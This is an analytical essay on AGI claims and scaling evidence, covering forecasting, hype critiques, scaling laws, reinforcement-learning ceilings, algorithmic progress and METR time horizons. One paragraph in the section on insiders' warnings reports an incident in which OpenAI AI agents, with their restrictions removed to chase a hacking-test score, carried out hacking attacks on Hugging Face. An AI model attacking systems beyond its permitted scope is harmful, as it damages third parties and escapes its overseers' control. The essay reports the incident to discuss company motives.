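Critics argue that companies can change what they mean by AGI. AI Now points out that companies present each success of a language model as a step towards AGI, but when someone raises the models' lasting faults, they describe AGI as a wholly new paradigm that will overcome those faults. On this account, companies can keep promising AGI whether the results are good or bad.

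The predicted dates for AGI can also move. O'Sullivan says that forecasters have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. He thinks today's usual range of five to twenty years is soon enough to justify investing now but distant enough that forecasters won't be held to account for some time. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that in 2024 Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, a forecast that almost no outcome could contradict.

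The next step is to spend before there are returns. Investors in an ordinary business compare the cost of a factory with the sales they expect from it, but investors in AGI can multiply a small chance of success by an enormous prize. A 1 percent chance of capturing $100 trillion is worth $1 trillion on paper, which is more than OpenAI's valuation. Nobody can observe either number, so if a year of weak sales halves the estimated chance, someone can double the estimated prize and get the same answer.

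Finally, expressing doubt publicly may put a company at a disadvantage. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise, and the fear of missing out puts pressure on everyone else. O'Sullivan adds that researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built. If one laboratory announced that AGI was probably forty years away, its investors, engineers and chip suppliers might well prefer a rival with a bolder forecast, even if the laboratory was right.

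The evidence for this last step is thin. Hassabis says publicly that AGI may need one or two more big ideas, and he still runs one of the best-funded AI laboratories. LeCun raised over $1 billion while saying publicly that scaling language models wouldn't work. But both men offer investors a different or longer route to very powerful AI. Someone who also doubted that such AI could be built might find it much harder to raise money.

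The evidence that predicted dates keep moving back is mixed. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed forecasts. That fits O'Sullivan's account. But Belsunces Gonçalves records that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. If his date had stayed 17 years away, it would now be 2043. Recent forecasts from company leaders are still close to his original date. Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. In September 2024, Altman suggested superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, which means between 2030 and 2032 if "a few" is two or three.

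Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2023, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 13 years closer. But Sarma and colleagues also mention a prominent forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, who moved his date later, from about 2027 to about 2030. The closer survey dates could be wrong, because the same enthusiasm could affect everyone. Still, they make the promise easier to check, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a theory of deep hype.

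### Belief as a cause of progress

Forecasts also affect the outcomes they predict, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. In AI, optimism brings investment that pays for compute. The compute may produce more capable models, which strengthen the optimism.

Their example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies then adopted the trend as a target, and their trade association built its technology plans around it. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The makers of chips, factory equipment and software could all plan around the same target,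 which helped them meet it.

Some predictions come true simply because people believe them. A bank fails if enough depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their savings. Moore's law also depended on belief, which motivated enormously more research effort as the work became harder, but transistors had to be physically capable of shrinking too. AGI is similar to Moore's law in this respect. Investors who believe in AGI can fund data centres, but their belief can't make a model learn from experience.

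Moore's law was also a much clearer target than AGI. Engineers could count the components on a chip and see whether they were on schedule, whereas two laboratories that aim for AGI may mean different things by it. Laboratories do have more precise goals, such as a tenfold larger training run or a lower prediction error. These can coordinate investment as Moore's law did, but reaching them isn't the same as reaching AGI.

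AI Now sees a warning in the Strategic Computing Initiative, an ambitious AI programme on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Military hopes and fear of Japanese competition drove the programme, and like today's scaling it relied on more computing power and data. It failed by its own standards, but that shows only that the methods and computers of the time fell short. OpenAI's funding round of February 2026 was 110 times the programme's spending in nominal dollars, and OpenAI's models can already do useful work.

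Investors' optimism can fund the early rounds of scaling much more easily than the late ones. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds one step of ability. A wave of optimism that doubles spending then adds about 0.3 of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30. Better algorithms and cheaper chips help, but if progress relied on spending alone, investors would have to increase their funding exponentially to keep ability rising at a steady pace, and eventually the money has to come from customers.

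O'Sullivan describes another way the prophecy fulfils itself. As resources flow to large language models, researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI join the big laboratories, and "the future narrows to match the prediction". Even if language models never become AGI, money alone can make them the dominant form of AI, and their dominance would then look like proof that they were the best method. Investors have put billions into LeCun's and other alternatives, which suggests that the narrowing is far from complete, although those sums are small compared with OpenAI's.

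Reflexivity means that the path can be both a commercial story and real. If investors lost faith tomorrow, laboratories would train fewer large models and progress would probably slow, so belief is one of the causes of progress. This also makes it harder to judge whether scaling leads to AGI. If a financial crash stopped the spending in 2027 and AGI didn't arrive by 2030, critics could say that the bubble had burst, while supporters could say that scaling had never been fully tried.

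### Why motive doesn't settle the matter

A company can profit from a claim that is true. Belsunces Gonçalves compares the uncertainty around AGI with the doubt that tobacco companies manufactured about the dangers of smoking. The comparison is useful, but researchers proved the tobacco companies wrong by comparing the health of smokers and non-smokers, not by pointing to the companies' motive. The motive explained why the companies kept denying the results.

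A commercial motive changes how much weight an executive's testimony deserves. If an executive would announce that AGI is near whether or not it is, the announcement isn't evidence for or against the claim. A listener should ignore it and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the executive's word.

That is difficult when companies also influence the measurements. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public ranking but released a substantially different version to the public. These cases justify distrust of particular scores better than a general suspicion of anyone who sells AI does.

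The idea also predates the money. Lawfare, discussing the critic Adam Becker, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had developed a loosely shared vision of transformative AI long before ChatGPT. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the 1950s and to Good. None of these people could have been defending OpenAI's valuation. Yudkowsky is also unlikely to be promoting AI development, since he has called for it to stop.

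Critics can reply that the origin of an idea doesn't explain its success. O'Sullivan says that the idea of superintelligence spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, gave it money and access to governments. That history is plausible, but philanthropists who fund research into a danger aren't selling a product, so this is an argument about influence rather than profit. It also applies to almost any successful cause, including sound ones such as climate science, which needed funding and political access too.

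Skeptics also have commercial motives. LeCun's company becomes more valuable if investors conclude that language models are a dead end, and authors sell books by debunking AI. Dismissing every claim made by someone with a financial interest would leave very few people to listen to.

The critique also includes factual claims about AI, which have to be judged on their own evidence. In 2025, AI Now supported its case by claiming that AI can't create anything and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. The mathematical results AI has produced since then are strong evidence against this claim. AI Now could drop it and keep most of its argument about power, because a technology can be both highly capable and commercially oversold.

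### What insiders' warnings reveal

In 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks they are wrong about the technology and that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key inventions away. But he doesn't think they are pretending. The more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he believes that a commitment to futurist ideas drives their behaviour.

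He applies this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's experiments with AI agents led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions from the agents because it badly wanted to do well on a hacking test. He accepts that the planned stock market listing may have added pressure, since a high score would have impressed investors. But his main explanation is that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. The incident fits either explanation, so his judgement rests mostly on his conversations with insiders.

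Further evidence of sincerity comes from *The Myth of AGI*, a hostile article in Tech Policy Press. It mentions that Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The article treats this as mysticism, and perhaps it was, but he had little reason to make a sales pitch to his colleagues.

AI Now and O'Sullivan read the warnings as a form of promotion, because saying that a product might destroy the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. AI Now argues that frightened critics and enthusiastic promoters support the same picture of AI, and that talk of extinction encourages people to adopt the systems it is supposed to restrain. According to O'Sullivan, a company that warns of catastrophe makes itself look indispensable, because the public needs somebody responsible to build the dangerous machine first. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the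 example of Worldcoin, an identity and payment system that Altman also co-founded. It offers protection against some of the problems that advanced AI might cause, so Altman is involved in selling both the AI and the protection.

Reading executives' statements as marketing is reasonable in some cases, but almost any statement can be read that way. If optimism and alarm are both marketing, we can't use either to judge who is sincere. Suppose we start out thinking that an executive is equally likely to be a sincere believer or a cynical promoter. If sincere believers issue warnings 40 percent of the time and cynics 20 percent of the time, a warning raises the odds of sincerity from 1:1 to 2:1. If cynics issue warnings just as often as believers do, the odds stay at 1:1, so a warning doesn't make cynicism more likely either.

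How much a company risks by giving a warning is a better guide to whether it is sincere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which discourages boasting. But companies also list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this warning appears among others about the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. Anthropic therefore risked little by including it. The warning is also about what could happen, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that AGI will arrive.

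Amodei's decision to delay Anthropic's next pretraining run is a bigger sacrifice, because idle chips still cost money and competitors can use the time. But the delay is only about six weeks, and customers may value a reputation for caution. His call for legal speed limits is harder to interpret, because they would slow Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, and Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour rich, established companies over startups. An employee who resigns in protest and gives up valuable shares provides stronger evidence of sincerity, since they don't benefit if the company looks powerful.

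Even a warning given at great personal sacrifice is evidence about what the person giving it believes. Insiders may know about unreleased models, which would make their fears worth taking seriously, but they also work among people whom the companies hired partly for their belief in AGI. As in the example of the 1,000 founders, a company that selects believers would end up with sincere employees.

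## What scaling experiments show and where they stop

Evidence from scaling experiments doesn't depend on whether anyone at an AI company is sincere. A researcher chooses a model's size and the amount of training text, trains the model, and measures how well it predicts text that wasn't in the training data. Anyone with enough chips can repeat the experiment, and academics and rival companies have done so.

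### The first scaling laws

The best-known early experiments come from OpenAI, where Amodei then worked. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss, *L*, which is the average penalty per token for predicting badly, and fitted three formulas:

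*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

*L*(*D*) = (*D*₀ / *D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

*N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and word position. *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the training compute, divided optimally between model size and training length. *N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ are constants that depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Each formula applies when the other quantities don't limit the model's performance.

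These are power laws, so multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much, because (2^20)^−0.05 = 1/2. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the trend holds over many orders of magnitude, but that he would have called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

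The experiments are interventions in Woodward's and Pearl's sense. Kaplan and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data themselves, rather than comparing the models of companies with more and fewer chips. They kept the kind of text and the test the same and measured how the loss changed. They also held the number of parameters fixed and changed the model's shape. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so the gains from size did not come mainly from depth.

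### A floor under the loss

Kaplan's formulas can't hold forever, because they would eventually bring the loss to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no reader can be certain which word follows "My favourite colour is". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, allowed for this. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a single formula:

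*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which scaling cannot remove. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a bigger model has to train it on less text.

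The two teams disagreed about how to make that choice. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's existing model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Since both models used the same compute, compute can't be the only thing that determines ability.

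The floor also changes the worked example, because only the loss above *E* can fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates of how fast this excess shrinks. It gives an exponent of 0.154 for Hoffmann's experiments and 0.093 for its own, which used different text. Halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute at 0.154 and about 1,700 times at 0.093. The factor of a million comes from the formula without a floor. Returns diminish steeply on any of these estimates, because each further halving multiplies the compute needed by the same factor again, but how steeply is uncertain.

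### Why the laws are hard to extend

Much of the disagreement between the two teams came from details of training such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for short and long runs. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on less data look worse than it was.

Settings matter most for small models, which are the ones researchers can afford to experiment on. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 they could see one but their estimate was imprecise, and they got an accurate estimate only with 256. About 8 percent of random settings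 came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

So "the same method at a larger scale" is a slightly imprecise idea. The scaling law holds for the best-tuned version of each model, and finding that version takes work. If an experimenter tunes carelessly, the small models may perform much worse than they could, and the results will then overstate the benefit of scale.

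*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits the original runs well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. This is a reason to distrust exact forecasts of loss from long extrapolations, but it doesn't show that larger models have stopped improving.

### From prediction error to ability

People mostly want to know what a model can do, which the formulas don't cover. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of *emergent abilities*, which they define as abilities absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of short sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depends on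 more than the task, and Wei and colleagues suggest that better data could lower it.

Wei and colleagues describe one case that is a useful warning to critics of scaling. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google then enlarged its ordinary left-to-right model, PaLM, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the larger version beat chance without that change. But Wei and colleagues also mention dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of the time did no better than chance.

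In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is then *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, that chance rises from 3 percent to 33 percent to 77 percent. A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers would show a sudden jump, even though the model had improved gradually.

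Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks that seemed to show emergence, the loss was falling while the scores stayed near chance. But they also found jumps in classification tasks, where answers can't be partly correct, so ignoring partial credit can't explain those jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also calls Schaeffer's conclusion less robust than it seems, because some jumps remain under continuous measures.

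On either view, larger models scored higher, so the dispute is mainly about forecasting. If underlying progress is always gradual, a researcher with the right measure could predict an ability before it appeared. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. A payroll program that gets four digits out of five right is useless, and someone who knew only that the digits were improving would still have to work out when the whole answer would become reliable.

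Attempts to forecast test scores from loss have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth relationship between loss and score in 18 of them, or 39 percent. In the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. The pattern for a task could also change between research groups. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

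Some of this irregularity may reflect the experiments more than the models. One reading test showed no trend across models whose losses were too similar, but showed one across models with a wider range of losses. A more encouraging result, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on in their 2026 work, is that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. If so, loss largely determines what such models can do, even when nobody can predict which abilities a given loss will bring. But models trained on different text can have the same loss and different abilities.

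### The shape of the curve in reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining. For reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large systematic study, which took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of the problems, and regularly checked what share of its attempts at those were correct. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

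*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of correct attempts after spending compute *C* on reinforcement learning, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the climb is. (*A* and *B* have nothing to do with the constants in Hoffmann's formula.)

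Suppose a model starts at 20 percent accuracy, has a ceiling of 61 percent, and improves with a *B* of 2. It reaches 40.5 percent at compute *C*ₘ and 60.6 percent at ten times that compute. The next tenfold increase adds only 0.4 percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent by calculating the model's final outputs with more numerical precision. Letting the model reason at greater length also raised it, as did using a larger model, which overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. For a fixed model and set of problems, more reinforcement learning therefore helps only up to a ceiling, and a developer who reaches it has to change something else to improve further.

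The ceiling is hard to estimate before performance approaches it, because the middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both shapes fit the data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) almost perfectly. The paper's forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' longest run also tested a doubling, from 50,000 to 100,000 hours, whereas Kaplan's trends covered many powers of ten. Amodei's report that performance rises with the logarithm of training time is therefore compatible with a later plateau.

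### What each kind of compute costs

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* tried to estimate how much more reinforcement learning a model needs to match the gain from more thinking time, or inference compute. It used charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. With 100 times the inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent. With 100 times the reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

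Ord then combined this with older estimates to compare both with pretraining. His unit was the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. Each jump used about 100 times more pretraining compute.

| Where the extra compute goes | Increase needed for one such jump | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 100 times | Once per model |
| Inference | About 1,000 times | Every time someone uses the model at that level |
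| Reinforcement learning | About 1 million times | Once per model |

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because developers spent so little on it. If it costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord thought the leading laboratories were probably close to this point, with perhaps one or two cheap jumps left. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have since begun to match and overtake pretraining.

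Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original charts, and Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as a widely used older one. Ord's factor of a million is even less certain because it multiplies several rough estimates.

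Epoch AI also points out that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for that score in December, at about a third of the cost. If prices fell tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

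This is a good answer to the worry that long reasoning will stay expensive. It doesn't settle whether extra compute will keep producing new abilities, because the price of a task can fall only once some model can do it. Ord's forecast covered only cheap scaling by known methods, so the faster progress that Amodei reported in September 2026 doesn't contradict it. That progress does suggest that developers found other ways to improve their models.

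### Several changes at once

Outside a controlled experiment, it is much harder to tell which kind of scaling caused an improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) shows this problem clearly. It is the most careful attempt to find out whether progress has sped up, and it uses four measures.

| Measure | What it tracks | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A combined score from many tests | Yes |
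| METR time horizon | The length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Results from several mathematics tests of different difficulty | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools | No |

Epoch AI took the logarithm of time horizons from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so a steady doubling appears as a straight line. To put results from different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model. For each question, it estimated a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer rises along an S-curve as *a*(θ − *b*) increases.

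Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third was a line that could bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five steepened over time: a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well but predict poorly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models and tested it on those released over the next six months. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated the test.

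On the first three measures, the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Some of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. This may be because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of test. But there was also only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a real change. The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

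There is good evidence of acceleration in those fields, but it doesn't show the cause. Within a few months, developers began using more inference compute, relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning. An experiment to separate the effects of these three changes would need eight kinds of model, one for each combination. Most existing models are of only two kinds, older ones with little of any of the three and newer ones with all of them.

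In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that longer reasoning accounts for most of the recent improvement in AI. His clearest case is a pair of Anthropic models, one of which was probably the starting point for the other. When both used the same number of tokens, the version with extra reinforcement learning was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came when it reasoned for about 30 times as long. But the longer reasoning would have helped much less without that training, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between training and reasoning length.

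### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

The same difficulty affects the larger question of how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this gain by adding and removing individual inventions in small models. Most inventions cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together cut it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

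They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. At one level of loss the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower, better level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives these contributions:

- the move from LSTMs to early transformers: about 352 times
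- the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's balance of size and data: about 3.7 times
- everything else they included: about 2.6 times

The product is about 3,360, and the first two factors make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions came from just two, which became more valuable as developers bought more chips.

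If that is right, the question of how much progress came from compute has no single answer, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. A laboratory that adopted the transformer but kept its models small would have gained little, while one that scaled up with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more chips to get the same results. The measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of the same series of modern models grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. If spending on compute levelled off, gains from algorithms might therefore slow too, although the ten-year forecasts of effective compute treat the two as independent.

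The weak point of Gundlach and colleagues' study is its extrapolation. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho objects in Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* that they had to extend their results by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on changes in training data.

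Those changes may matter more than the algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, written for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. The historical record lacks this kind of comparison. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the newest recipe, and the two effects were mostly independent. Patel and Han warn that better recipes also make very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show, and that large models may benefit less from carefully chosen text.

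Published estimates of the overall rate should therefore carry wide margins of error. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho finds that their error bars run from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. His best guess is a factor of about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Estimates can also seem to agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that all imply a halving of cost every six to eight months, but two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one.

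### Which causal claims the experiments support

When researchers increase parameters, data and compute together and tune each model properly, the loss falls. Several laboratories have found this across many model sizes. The evidence that scale raises average ability is also strong, but it is patchy for particular tasks. In reinforcement learning, scaling has a clear effect up to a ceiling.

Scaling experiments support the claim that scale is necessary, but only for the methods tested. With a fixed training method and dataset, there is no known way to reach a low loss without a lot of compute. But Chinchilla did better than Gopher with the same compute, and better data cut the compute requirement twelvefold in Patel and Han's small models. No experiment on transformers can show how much compute AGI would need with a method that nobody has invented yet.

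No scaling experiment shows that scale is sufficient for AGI. For that to be true, there must be some level of loss at which a model would be an AGI, and the scaling formulas don't identify one. There may be no such level, because the loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token in a passage. Kaplan and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens, and a model could predict those as well as is theoretically possible and still be unable to remember anything from a week earlier.

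The claim that scale will be sufficient soon is also a claim about timing. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, halving the excess loss would take a little over three years with the exponent from Hoffmann's experiments and more than five with Gundlach's. These forecasts of prediction error are useful as long as the trends hold and the money lasts. To turn them into a date for AGI, researchers would need to know what a model with half the excess loss could do, and so far they have had to train the models to find out.

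## Whether the gains are general

By late 2026, developers had released enough large models for researchers to see what the gains amount to in practice. High scores alone don't show that scaling leads to AGI. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive work, a model's ability must also carry over to kinds of work that nobody trained it for. A model that has practised on vast numbers of programming problems will probably solve the next one, but that is little evidence that it could plan a hospital's budget.

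### Longer software tasks

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited measure of progress. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to a model six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A standard form of such a curve is

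1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 percent. If *k* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 6 hours and 45 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

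The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The estimated doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

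Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably fall below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. In January the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her guess much too conservative. But the November result was close to her original guess, although on a harder set of tasks.

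None of these horizons is precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours because the old test had too few long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

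These results are strong evidence of progress in software but weaker evidence of generality. METR's original tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who start out knowing nothing about the project. Ability is uneven even within software. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

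### Mathematics and physics

AI's best mathematical results go beyond practice on familiar problems, because they solve problems that people had tried and failed to solve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have solved several important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which took 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still had to turn the method into a complete proof that a computer could check.

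Chandra and colleagues also mention a proof in percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through a random grid. It shows that, in two or more dimensions, there is no infinite connected cluster at the exact threshold above which one appears. In some other cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

To test AI agents on physics, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in eleven areas, ranging from fluid flow to black holes. An expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Many were variations on published calculations. One required finding the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five dimensions. Each answer was a number or a list of numbers that an agent couldn't easily guess.

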